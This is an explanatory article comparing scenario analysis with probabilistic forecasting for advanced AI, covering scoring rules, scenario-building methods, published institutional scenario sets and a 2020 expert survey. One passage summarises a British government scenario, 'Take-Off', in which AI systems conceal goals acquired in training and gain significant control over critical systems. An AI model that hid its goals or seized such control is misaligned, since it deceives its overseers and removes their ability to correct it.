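# Scenario analysis for advanced AI, and why forecasters dispute its value

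## What a scenario claims and what a forecast claims

In scenario analysis, people describe several courses that events could take, in enough detail to follow how one thing leads to another, and ask what each would mean for them. Military planners used the method in the 1950s, companies adopted it at the end of the 1960s, and it is now common in town planning and in energy and climate research. Researchers also apply it to advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where past data are a poor guide to what comes next. But forecasting researchers, above all the psychologist Philip Tetlock, have argued that detailed scenarios make people overestimate how likely the described events are. To judge that criticism, readers need to know what scenario writers claim and how it differs from what forecasters claim.

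A scenario describes a course of events that could happen, including its causes and steps, without claiming that it will happen. Kosow and Gaßner (2008), in *Methods of future and scenario analysis*, find that most authors agree a scenario describes both a possible future situation and the path that leads to it. "Machines do most office work" describes only an end state. It becomes a scenario once the author adds how firms got there from today. Scenario analysis means building and using such descriptions methodically, and it is usually called scenario planning when an organisation does it to make decisions.

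In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) collected 77 published definitions and counted the words in them. The most common was "future", followed by "description", "possible", "plausible" and "story". They also found that scenarios normally come in sets and differ meaningfully from one another. Neither "probable" nor "likely" is among the 26 most frequent terms, partly because most of the definitions came from the intuitive logics school, which emphasizes plausibility. Another school works with probable futures.

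A forecast is a claim about a future event that somebody can later check, usually with a probability and a date. *What forecasts (seem to) mean* (1994), an article in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, defines a forecast as a set of probabilities attached to a set of future events. It also says that users often misunderstand forecasts because the event itself is ambiguous, which is also a serious problem in forecasts about AI.

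Planners took the word "scenario" from the film business. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, wrote hypothetical stories about how wars might begin and escalate. By one account, relayed by Spaniol and Rowland, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the label because he found Hollywood's newer word, "screenplay", undignified. Kahn liked that it emphasised making up a story more than forecasting. His explanation of the method, from the 1967 book *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener, is available from the Hudson Institute as *The Use of Scenarios*. Critics had called scenarios divorced from reality, and Kahn answered that "the scenario is not used as a predictive device". He warned analysts against keeping to the most probable situations, since history often turns out implausibly. The oil company Shell later made the method famous in business, though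 admirers and critics still argue over Shell's record with it.

### How forecasters keep score

If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 80 percent, her forecast is compatible with the event happening and with it not happening. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, instead measures how far her probability was from the outcome. The score for one question is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the probability she gave and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Her overall score is the average over all her questions, and a lower score is better.

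A forecaster who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50 percent to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster who keeps saying 80 percent but is right only half the time does worse, with an average of 0.34.

Because the error is squared, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true frequency. If events of a certain kind happen with frequency *p*, a forecast of *f* has an expected score of (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when *f* equals *p*. With *p* at 0.8, a forecaster who says 80 percent can expect a score of 0.16, and one who says 90 percent for effect can expect 0.17. Exaggeration worsens the expected score, though nobody would notice the difference over a handful of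 questions.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 80 percent of the events given an 80 percent chance should happen. Masterton, in *What to do with a forecast?*, argues that under certain conditions, how one should respond to a forecast depends entirely on what one believes about the forecaster's calibration. But a weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated without helping anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones.

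In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities on the same questions, and organisers score them on the outcomes. Superforecasters are people who have ranked near the top of such tournaments for accuracy. In a Delphi survey, a method RAND developed, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. They never meet face to face, and a facilitator passes information between them. *The Delphi method*, part of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, explains that the facilitator has a large influence on how well the survey goes. A Delphi survey can produce a date or a probability, but the procedure doesn't include checking the answer against events. It can also be used for purposes other than forecasting. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) used one to draw up a research agenda. Of the 32 experts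 invited, 15 took part, and 12 stayed to rate the proposed questions and methods.

### Four sentences about AI

The difference between scenarios and forecasts is easiest to see in particular sentences. All four that follow are invented.

"At its recent rate of growth, the length of software task that AI systems can finish alone will reach one working month in 2029." People constantly switch between two readings of an extrapolation like this. If the speaker means that the trend will hold, a measurement in 2029 can show her wrong, provided she has said how much error she allows. A trend line alone gives one value per date, which makes it a deterministic forecast in David B. Stephenson's proposed classification of forecasts; a probabilistic forecast would give a spread of values. If she means only "supposing that the rate continues", a mistake in her arithmetic could refute her, but nothing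 that happens in 2029 could.

Extending a trend line can predict very accurately what will happen. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of Russell and Norvig, who plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 in the 1995 edition of their AI textbook. They extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess had an accepted rating scale and thirty years of data, which most questions about AI lack.

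"There is a 30 percent probability that by the end of 2029 an AI system will complete, unaided, a software project that takes a skilled engineer a month" is a forecast in the full sense. The forecaster must settle beforehand what "unaided" means and who decides whether the event happened. Her Brier score, where lower is better, will be 0.49 if it happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, but neither result would show that 30 percent was wrong. Only a set of similar forecasts could show that, for instance if half of the events she gives a 30 percent probability come true.

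A scenario might describe how a capability spreads: a hospital chain lets AI systems write its discharge letters, costs fall, rival chains copy it, insurers begin to require it, and five years later few junior doctors can write one. If no hospital ever does this, the author can reply that she only said it could happen. Kosow and Gaßner accept this and write that scenario methods do not use the test of falsifiability that applies to scientific theories. They ask for plausibility, meaning that the path must not be impossible, and consistency, meaning that its parts must not contradict each other. Their example of an inconsistent scenario assumes both shrinking research into drinking-water technology and great progress in it. The hospital story would also be inconsistent if it included a privacy law forbidding the letters that insurers demand. A critic can also attack the causal links, for example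 by arguing that insurers have no reason to care who writes a letter.

Objections to a scenario mostly concern its reasoning, so critics can raise them as soon as it is published. But if a set of scenarios was supposed to span the possibilities and none of them resembles what happened, the set left out something important, even if none of them was a prediction. Some practitioners are therefore too generous to scenarios. The website worker-participation.eu, for example, lists "never right or wrong" among their characteristics.

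A ministry's contingency plan might read, "If AI systems come to carry out more than half of AI research, the ministry will redo its safety review within thirty days." The threshold comes from Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that recommends tying plans to observable triggers. Planners call such a threshold an indicator if it is more likely to be crossed under one scenario than under another. The plan doesn't predict that AI systems will do this much of the research, so it isn't mistaken if they never do. It fails if the threshold is crossed and nobody notices, or if the review comes too late to matter. There is a real chance that nobody would notice, since Sarma and colleagues point out that AI companies are best placed to measure this kind of automation but may be reluctant to share the figures, and outsiders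 would have to guess from indirect signs.

### Exploratory, normative and "most likely" scenarios

Lena Börjeson and colleagues' *Scenario types and techniques* (2006) sorts scenarios by whether the user needs to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a target.

An exploratory scenario describes what can happen. Its author starts from the present and follows the driving forces forward, whether or not anyone would like the result. The hospital story is an example. A normative scenario describes how to reach a future that people want. Its author often works backwards from the goal to the present, which is called backcasting. If the goal is that by 2035 every pupil has a reliable AI tutor and schools still employ as many teachers, the author would ask what budgets, tests and laws had to be in place by 2030, and then by 2027. A critic can argue that these steps do not lead to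 the goal or, unlike with an exploratory scenario, that the goal is not worth having once it is described in detail.

The distinction between exploratory and normative scenarios is not sharp. Kosow and Gaßner observe that even someone writing an exploratory scenario must choose which factors to include, and that this choice involves value judgments. Practitioners often combine the two kinds deliberately, first exploring what might happen and then working out a strategy.

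The single "most likely" scenario comes closest to a forecast, and people dispute whether it should be called a scenario at all. Börjeson and colleagues include predictive studies because many practitioners use the word that way, but they concede that Kahn and Wiener would have refused to. One common version is the reference or "business as usual" scenario, which shows what follows if nobody makes any new decisions. If it turns out wrong, its author can excuse the failure by saying that somebody may have read it and acted.

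Calling a scenario "most likely" ranks it above the others but doesn't give it a probability that can be scored with the Brier formula. The most likely of four scenarios might have a probability of 30 percent, or less if the set leaves out some possible futures. Readers tend to overlook even the ranking. Kosow and Gaßner report that people repeatedly mistake a scenario for the only possible future, even when alternatives are presented beside it.

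### Where scenario analysis stands among forecasting methods

The two standard classes of forecasting methods are statistical and judgmental. Statistical methods, such as trend extrapolation (the most common) and econometric models, calculate an estimate from data. Judgmental methods get the estimate from people, through interviews, surveys, the Delphi method, tournaments or prediction markets, where participants bet on outcomes and the prices serve as probabilities. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, following an earlier textbook on technology forecasting, put scenario analysis in neither class and call it an auxiliary technique.

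Other authors classify scenario analysis differently. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting* places it among the judgmental methods but describes it as "fundamentally different" from the others, because a Delphi panel aims at a likely outcome, while each scenario may have a low probability. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since methods are usually classified by where an estimate comes from, and a scenario exercise can end without any estimate. Wright (2025), in *Using judgment to anticipate the future*, makes the same distinction between methods that aim at single quantities or outcomes and the broader anticipation that scenarios offer.

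Scenario and forecasting methods overlap a good deal. Scenario builders regularly start from extrapolated trends or the results of a Delphi survey, and Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, counted 23 variations of scenario technique in eight categories. Yet researchers in the two fields have not learned much from each other. Fildes (2022), in *Scenarios, strategic conversations, and forecasting*, complains that writers on scenarios still neglect forecasting, and that it remains unclear whether scenarios offer more than plausible stories.

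### Why AI invites the method

Much of the writing on advanced AI concerns its trajectory, meaning how AI capabilities develop and spread over a period of years, and what effects they have. A common question is whether and when this trajectory leads to transformative AI, which would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The trajectory is hard to forecast for reasons that have little to do with forecasters' skill.

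Hardly any long-range forecasts have resolved. Someone who gave a probability in 2020 for an event in 2040 has no Brier score for it yet, and a good record on questions about next year may not carry over to questions about the next twenty years. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

Forecasts of advanced AI also lack a settled target. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, though the two descriptions sound similar. Rewording the question can move the date by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. Better definitions would help only partly, since people with similar training and the same data still reach very different conclusions.

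The trend may also break. Progress could speed up beyond anything in the past data if AI systems take over much of AI research, or it could stall, as it has before, if money, computing power or ideas run short. A pair of scenarios can include both possibilities, which an extrapolated line leaves out.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should treat AI forecasts much as defence planners treat scenarios, by preparing for plausible and consequential futures without waiting for agreement on their probabilities. They still see value in prediction and think that trends in computing power and investment are informative. But under their approach, planners must rely on someone's judgment of what is plausible. For long-range AI scenarios, there are too few resolved outcomes to check such judgments against a record, or to show whether forecasters are calibrated.

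## How AI scenarios are built

A team writing AI scenarios has to choose a handful of futures from a practically unlimited number. Scenario builders have developed several procedures for this, and the simplest starts from two uncertainties.

### Two axes and four futures

The two-axis method comes from the intuitive logics school, which runs from Kahn to Shell. A group first chooses a decision to examine and a date, then lists the forces that could affect the result and ranks them by impact and uncertainty. Forces with a large impact and little uncertainty, such as an ageing population, go into every scenario as background. The group then picks two forces that rank high on both counts, describes two contrasting outcomes for each, and combines these outcomes to get four futures. Members write an account of how the world reached each future, check the accounts for contradictions, and name indicators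 that would show which future is approaching.

Suppose a ministry wants to know how heavily its services should rely on AI in 2032. It lists forces that include the pace of capability progress, the concentration of control over the best systems, the supply of chips and electricity, public trust, and relations between the United States and China. It decides that chips and electricity matter mostly through their effect on pace, and chooses pace and concentration as its axes. Progress is "slow" if people in 2032 still have to check most long tasks that AI systems carry out, and "fast" if the systems do most remote office work unaided. Control is "concentrated" if two or three developers decide who may use the best systems, and "dispersed" if dozens offer comparable ones and anybody can download some of them.

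The four futures might go as follows:

- **Slow and concentrated.** Each new system costs more to train and improves less. Smaller developers give up, and the ministry rents from two suppliers that raise their prices every year.
- **Slow and dispersed.** The leading developers hit a technical limit and imitators catch up. AI becomes a cheap utility, for fraudsters as well as for the ministry.
- **Fast and concentrated.** One developer uses its own systems to speed up its research and pulls away from the rest. The ministry gets excellent services on terms it can't negotiate.
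- **Fast and dispersed.** Somebody leaks the weights of a very capable system, the numbers it learned in training, and within months every company and criminal group can run a copy.

The consistency check mostly concerns the first and last of these stories. If progress is slow, the author needs to explain why rivals don't catch up with the leaders, for instance because the leaders have bought up the chip supply. If fast progress takes enormous data centres, dozens of developers could hardly keep pace, so the last story needs a leak to explain how they do. The two axes are not independent, and an author who fills in all four boxes without noticing this will write at least one inconsistent story.

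The number of months by which freely downloadable systems trail the best commercial ones would be a better indicator than total investment in AI. That gap is more likely to grow if control is becoming concentrated, whereas investment could rise in all four futures. The article *Artificial Canaries* proposes a method for finding indicators that give early warning of transformative AI, and borrows ideas for using them from participatory technology assessment, which includes people beyond the usual experts.

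The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) also uses two axes, advances in AI and trends in talent, to build four futures for 2030. It draws on the views of chief strategy officers and other experts. A ministry that used talent as its second axis would spend the workshop talking about training, while one that used concentration would talk about market power.

Two axes also leave out much that matters. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) uses six uncertainties, and two of its scenarios would fall in the same "fast and concentrated" box. In "Transformation Economy", AI systems can do most remote work from 2029. They are generally safe, but they displace a large share of cognitive workers, and most of the profits go abroad. In "Take-Off", AI systems outperform experts at virtually everything, conceal goals they picked up in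 training, and have gained significant control over critical systems. An author with only four boxes would have to choose one of these stories or merge them, and readers couldn't tell from the grid what had been left out.

A single axis for "concentration" is also too crude, because one plausible world belongs at both ends of it. The office expects the frontier market to stay highly concentrated while capabilities behind the frontier become cheap and widely available.

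### Building from many variables

Morphological analysis lets a team work with more than two uncertainties. The team lists its variables and the values each can take, forms every combination, and removes those whose values are inconsistent with each other. The number of combinations grows quickly, since *n* yes-or-no variables give 2ⁿ of them, so nine give 512.

A set of 512 futures is too many to judge carefully one by one, so teams check small groups of values. Nine variables with two values each form 36 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, which makes 144 checks. Each combination the team rejects eliminates a quarter of the futures, or 128, though some futures are eliminated by more than one rejection. An impossible combination of three values eliminates 64.

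The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, chose this approach because it wanted more dimensions than two axes allow. Its team began with 25 variables that could alter important policy or investment decisions, then kept nine that were reasonably independent of each other and neither too early nor too late in the chain of causes. It left out job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become.

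Each of the nine variables has a definition with a threshold. "Automated AI R&D" means that AI agents could speed up the whole of AI research and development at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses them that way. The other eight variables cover economically useful agents, guardrails against misuse, methods for keeping very capable systems aligned with their developers' goals, the American lead over China, whether one developer is clearly ahead, powerful downloadable models, an escalating US-China rivalry, and a binding international safety agreement.

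The Centre explains four of its exclusions, and its reasons differ in kind. It excluded an AI arms race without automated AI research as unrealistic, because governments would probably not make AI a national security priority without the rapid gains that automation brings. Critics could dispute that causal claim. The Centre left out futures with neither automated research nor a reliable alignment method because alignment would matter less in them. It also left out a future in which nobody misuses powerful downloadable models on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. Readers therefore can't judge how dangerous downloadable models are from how often they are misused in the scenarios.

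The remaining exclusion shows why exact definitions matter. The Centre ruled out a clear front-runner combined with a narrow American lead over China, unless there is an international agreement. Its list of variables defines a narrow lead as less than one year, but its explanation of the rule describes the United States as at least one year ahead. Under the first definition, the rule works if the front-runner is American, because a developer a year ahead of everyone is also a year ahead of China. But read literally, the rule also excludes a future in which a Chinese developer leads by a year, even though that future is not contradictory.

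The four rules, applied strictly, would still leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The Centre then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines, and unless it used many further rules, this grouping did most of the narrowing. The team asked which world states policymakers most needed to consider, and whether changing a variable within a storyline would alter their decisions. If not, it merged the variant into another scenario.

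Twenty experts from academia, civil society and government then commented on the drafts. The Centre for Future Generations excluded people with direct industry affiliations. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but in response to the experts' comments it added a second ending in which the rivals settle into a lasting standoff. The published set, *The future of AI*, has five scenarios: a plateau, a world dominated by big AI companies, diplomacy, an arms race and a take-off. Most of them have alternative endings.

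The Centre also added graphs. In its projections, the computing power used for the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the plateau scenario and 3.5-fold in the take-off scenario, then more slowly in both. The team chose these rates to match the stories, using outside projections as upper limits. These projections make the scenarios easier to compare but are not separate evidence for any of them.

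The Government Office for Science built the first edition of its scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. It gave each of five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It then tested every outcome against every other, which cut the combinations to 13. The experts voted for the five scenarios they found most diverse and informative. Thirteen candidates allow 1,287 sets of five, so other voters could easily have produced a different report from the same analysis.

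For the 2026 edition, the office revised this framework. It split labour displacement from adoption, so a scenario can treat how widely people use AI separately from what happens to jobs. It also rewrote every narrative and added a more favourable scenario, "Augmented Growth". Each scenario now has separate scores from 1 to 5 for capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. The scenarios assume no policy intervention by the British government, because departments are supposed to test their own policies against them.

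The office acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI leads to more adoption, although laws, habits or mistrust could keep very capable systems out of most workplaces. The set also contains no future in which AI systems outperform experts at almost everything and control is widely dispersed, because progress slows in "Open Frontier", the scenario with the widest distribution. Someone using the two-axis method would at least have had to consider that combination, because the grid has a box for it.

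Instead of voting on finished scenarios, experts can rate their components. The call for participants *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk* describes a survey in which respondents rank individual conditions, which a morphological model then combines and clusters. This could reveal combinations that nobody had thought to write a scenario about.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, bases its scenarios on a single variable, the rate of AI progress. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They drew on published research, expert interviews, foresight methods and extrapolated trends. If progress stalls, AI systems in 2030 can quickly do tasks that take people hours, but they are unreliable and need a lot of help.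 If progress continues, they can do many digital professional tasks that take a person a month.

Hobbs and colleagues then score each scenario on nine capability indicators, from language and problem solving to physical manipulation. Eight variants cover uneven progress, such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital Only AI", in which AI keeps improving but remains weak in memory and robotics respectively. These scenarios describe what AI systems can do much more precisely than the British or Brussels sets, but they include little about who controls the systems or how governments behave.

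| Scenario set | Number of scenarios | Variables | Likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations, content to April 2025 | Five, most with alternative endings | Nine yes-or-no variables on capability, safety, competition and governance | Considered, then left out |
| Hobbs and colleagues, OECD, February 2026 | Four, with eight variants | Rate of progress, with scores on nine capability indicators | None |
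| Government Office for Science, June 2026 | Five | Six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5 | Outside the report's scope |

None of the three sets of scenarios includes probabilities. The Centre left them out because it wanted readers to think about each future and the decisions leading to it, and Hobbs and colleagues say the evidence is too uncertain. But the scenarios still include opinions about likelihood. The Government Office for Science writes that capabilities "will continue to increase" and that systems will likely be more autonomous by 2030, which are forecasts without numerical probabilities.

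### Mapping many routes

Four or five scenarios may be enough to test a policy, but they are too few to show which technical routes could lead to human-level AI. In 2009, 13 specialists in human-level AI met to draw up a roadmap with agreed milestones. They couldn't agree, largely because each tended to favour a roadmap that fitted their own research. The workshop ended with seven milestones, including understanding stories and passing an employment test, laid out on a grid taken from theories of child development. The organisers concluded that reaching human-level AI was like climbing a mountain with many paths, where it is hard to tell which is easiest.

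In *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Paradice recommend scenario mapping, their name for techniques that represent possible developments, here towards human-level AI (HLAI), as a directed graph of points, called nodes, joined by arrows. Each node is a possible technology or event, and an arrow from one to another means that the first helps bring about the second. Several arrows can lead to the same node, so experts who believe in different routes can put them all on one map. Traditional methods typically produce two to eight scenarios, while one existing mapping technique, scenario network mapping, handles 30 to 50.

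Ross Gruetzemacher developed two techniques of this type for AI. The first adapts scenario network mapping to the technical paths towards general AI. In the original mapping method, roughly 20 people meet for several sessions and produce several hundred possible developments. They reduce these to the 30 to 50 most plausible and connect them. Anyone who finds a development too vague can break it down into a smaller map. The finished map shows which developments depend on which others, but gives no dates or probabilities.

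*A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, 2019) describes the second technique, judgmental distillation mapping, as part of a wider forecasting framework. The forecaster collects trend data, existing forecasts and scenarios, and shows each expert a selection in an interview or questionnaire. The experts comment on the material and on how the technologies depend on each other. The forecaster then condenses everything into a map, which has between 6 and 30 nodes according to a table in the paper.

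Forecasters first assign a probability distribution over arrival dates to each of the map's starting nodes, the technologies close enough for ordinary forecasting methods. A computer then draws a date from each distribution, follows the arrows to calculate when the later technologies would arrive, and repeats this thousands of times. This procedure, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a distribution of arrival dates for each later technology.

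A scenario's probability depends heavily on how its developments are linked. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an AI system able to run a laboratory requires both reliable long-term memory and dexterous robots. Each has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2030, and the two are independent. The chance that both arrive by then is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. If either one were enough, the chance would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75 percent. Two experts who agree on the forecasts for memory and robots can therefore differ by a factor of three on the laboratory system if one thinks it requires both and the other thinks either is enough.

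Gruetzemacher tried both techniques in his dissertation, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2020), alongside a survey, interviews, an analysis of publications and a Delphi survey. He presents these trials as demonstrations that the methods can work for transformative AI. They couldn't show that the forecasts were accurate, because most of the technologies had yet to be developed. The sample map in the 2019 article doesn't show accuracy either, because he assigned its input distributions at random to illustrate the format. He also acknowledges that judgmental distillation is expensive, needs many experts with different backgrounds, and leaves the forecaster plenty of room for personal judgment when condensing the material.

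### Playing the future through

In a role-playing game, people acting as governments and companies decide how to react to events, whereas in the methods described so far an author decides for them. The scenario is whatever happens during play. The approach comes from military wargaming. Avin (2024) considers participatory methods such as workshops and role-plays perhaps the most promising tools for exploring AI futures, provided they are realistic, integrative and based on data.

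Shahar Avin also helped develop Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play the United States, China and AI developers such as Google, Microsoft or Baidu, all trying to build "radically transformative AI". The game began in 2018 as free-form role-play, and its developers gave it fixed rules the following year. As is usual in tabletop exercises, the teams choose their actions, the facilitators work out the consequences, and play continues from the changed situation. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play in total.

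The study mainly records what the three senior facilitators concluded from these games. A specialist in eliciting expert judgments questioned them in a structured way, and their answers fell into twelve recurring patterns. Cyber-espionage was widespread, and the theft of AI models or algorithms was among the most common events. Developers stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally. Teams usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. Chip supply interruptions slowed progress but didn't stop it.

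The facilitators also became much more worried that an AI race could lead to war, and more willing to accept China "winning" such a race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They came to believe that good outcomes almost always require coordination between actors with strong reasons to compete.

These lessons may not hold outside the game. The designers built it around conditions resembling a race, so it's no surprise that races usually develop. Whether several teams finish together presumably depends on the rules for research progress. One of the game's two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and the people who report the lessons also run the games. The players matter too. The facilitators noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to a president of the other.

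The findings about how players behave seem more informative. When a player promises safety in a negotiation and then cuts the safety budget, this shows that the game's incentives make breaking the promise tempting, which a lone scenario writer might have missed. But the players are not heads of government, and they lose nothing if their decisions start a war in the game.

### Would two teams reach the same scenarios?

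| Technique | What goes in | What comes out | Where teams are likely to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two axes | A ranked list of driving forces | Four stories | The choice of axes |
| Morphological analysis | Several variables with defined values | A shortlist of combinations, then a few stories | Which combinations to reject, group or prefer |
| Scenario mapping | Expert views on technologies and their links; trend data and forecasts in some versions | A graph of routes, sometimes with dates | Which links to draw, and how to condense the material |
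| Role-play | Roles, rules and players | One course of events per game, and patterns across games | The rules, the players and the facilitators' rulings |

An advantage of morphological analysis is that others can check a team's work if it publishes its variables and its reasons for rejecting combinations. But the Centre for Future Generations does not claim that its procedure is universally replicable. A second team could reproduce the 512 combinations exactly, but would probably not choose the same five scenarios, because the Centre selected them partly for their relevance to policy.

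The three institutional sets resemble each other in that each has at least one future in which progress slows or stops and one in which it accelerates sharply. This is weaker evidence of agreement because the teams did not work separately. Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who worked on the OECD scenarios, also contributed to the Centre's. So did two people who co-wrote AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. The first British set was published while the Centre's project was under way, and the Centre saw it as support for its choice of method.

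Even with these connections, the teams disagree about how little AI might improve. Hobbs and colleagues, who used information up to October 2025, consider it plausible that AI in 2030 will be about as capable as it was then. In the British set, published in June 2026, even the lowest capability score represents systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. Newer evidence explains part of the difference, since capabilities kept advancing between October and June. But progress up to June 2026 can't rule out a halt in 2027, so the British team must also have judged such a halt too implausible to include. A department that tested its plans only against the British set would not consider what happens if it has paid for improvements that don't arrive.

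## How AI forecasters scored scenario analysis

In 2020, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked people who work on AI forecasting to score 29 methods for importance and feasibility, as part of the Delphi survey behind their research agenda. Scenario analysis scored slightly below average on importance and slightly above average on feasibility. It also scored higher than forecasting tournaments, the method most closely associated with Tetlock. But so few people gave scores that chance could easily account for its position.

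### One round of ideas and one of scores

The survey began with four open questions. Two asked which questions researchers on AI progress should prioritise and which methods they should use to answer them. Respondents could write as much as they liked. Four facilitators then merged duplicate answers, paraphrased most of the rest and sorted them into lists. The facilitators estimated that about 60 percent of the views on methods favoured statistical modelling, 25 percent judgmental methods and 15 percent a mixture of the two.

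The 15 respondents could then discuss the lists anonymously in a shared document, where they left two minor comments. Finally, the facilitators sent round a spreadsheet and asked for scores from 1 to 5. They allowed blanks because they worried that people would otherwise drop out. Twelve people filled in at least part of the spreadsheet.

Unlike in a typical Delphi survey, the experts scored each item only once, so nobody knows whether their views would have converged in later rounds. The scores are closer to an ordinary poll on a jointly written list. In two other Delphi surveys on AI, experts also commented on their ratings. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave ratings with written comments in each of two rounds. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), 29 European experts explained their ratings in words. The 2020 scores come without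 reasons, so a low score for scenario analysis could mean that the rater thought it misleading or just found other methods more urgent.

### The scores

The table compares scenario analysis with six other methods. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows how many standard errors each method's importance score is above or below that of scenario analysis. A standard error is the typical error from asking only a few people.

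| Method | Importance (mean) | Standard deviation (ratings) | Feasibility (mean) | Gap in importance, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid methods (statistical and judgmental) | 4.52 | 0.83 (6) | 3.78 | +1.8 |
| Extrapolation | 4.07 | 0.65 (6) | 4.40 | +1.0 |
| Delphi | 3.69 | 0.94 (7) | 4.29 | +0.2 |
| **Scenario analysis** | **3.59** | **1.12 (9)** | **4.08** | – |
| Prediction markets | 3.18 | 1.59 (8) | 3.71 | −0.6 |
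| Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 1.18 (8) | 3.93 | −1.1 |
| Simulation and role-play games | 2.91 | 1.06 (9) | 4.38 | −1.3 |
| Average of all 29 methods | 3.64 | | 3.88 | |

Scenario analysis tied with simulation for 18th place in importance and tied for tenth in feasibility. The facilitators listed it among the 14 judgmental methods, although the same paper elsewhere calls it an auxiliary technique. It ranked seventh in importance within that group, with a score slightly above the group's average of 3.46.

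The rank of 18th makes scenario analysis look worse than it should, because not all 29 entries are alternatives to it. Forecasters can use it alongside literature reviews and "identifying clear and effective forecasting targets", which means writing good questions. Some entries are also whole classes of methods, such as "judgmental forecasting techniques", which only two people scored. Comparing scenario analysis with methods that might replace it, as the table does, is more informative.

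Hybrid methods got the highest importance score. The paper's table lists six ratings behind that score, but a footnote lists two. The footnote must be wrong, because two ratings always have the same mean and median, and the table gives a mean of 4.52 and a median of 5.

The low score for tournaments is surprising, since five of the 15 respondents had helped to build forecasting platforms. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not explain it. One possible reason is that tournaments need precisely worded questions, which are hard to write about AI. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) cites a forecaster who knew of at least five different ways to make "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence) precise enough to forecast. If organisers leave such a term vague, forecasters answer slightly different questions, but defining it takes a lot of effort.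 The panel gave identifying good forecasting targets 4.29, the second-highest importance score. Some members may have thought that tournaments would add little until this was done.

These scores come from the 2020 version of the paper. Gruetzemacher and colleagues published a journal version in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 2021. Its abstract gives no scores but draws the same conclusions, including that statistical methods seem more promising and that judgmental techniques can usefully supplement them.

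### How much nine ratings can show

Nine people rated the importance of scenario analysis. That is as many as rated any method, but it is still a very small number. The standard deviation of 1.12 describes how widely their ratings were spread. Dividing it by the square root of the number of ratings gives the standard error of the average:

1.12 / √9 ≈ 0.37

With nine ratings, a 95 percent confidence interval extends about 2.31 standard errors, or 0.86 points, on each side of the average, so it runs from roughly 2.7 to 4.5. If the nine raters were a random sample of AI forecasters, intervals calculated this way would contain the whole group's average rating 95 percent of the time. The interval covers about 43 percent of the scale and includes the average scores of all the other methods except hybrid methods.

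The ranking is just as fragile. If one rater had given scenario analysis a 4 instead of a 2, its average would have risen to 3.81 and its rank from 18th to 13th.

Scenario analysis leads forecasting tournaments by 0.60 points. The standard error of tournaments' score is 1.18 / √8, or about 0.42, and the standard error of the difference combines the two:

√(0.37² + 0.42²) ≈ 0.56

The lead of scenario analysis over tournaments is therefore only slightly larger than one standard error. Even if forecasters in general rated the two methods equally, about three in ten such surveys would show a gap at least this large. The lead of extrapolation over scenario analysis is no more reliable, so the survey doesn't show that AI forecasters prefer scenarios to tournaments, or extrapolation to scenarios.

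This calculation assumes that different people rated the two methods, but only twelve people gave any scores, so at least five must have rated both scenario analysis and tournaments. If generous raters gave high marks to both, the true uncertainty about the gap is smaller than 0.56. Checking this would require the individual ratings, and the paper's tables contain only summaries.

Scenario analysis has a median rating of 4, so at least five of the nine raters gave it 4 or more. Since the average was only 3.59, the other four must have given it about 3.1 or less on average. A majority thus thought the method important, and the rest were lukewarm or worse. The panel disagreed more about prediction markets, whose ratings had a standard deviation of 1.59, the largest for any method that more than two people rated.

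### An easy exercise and a hard question

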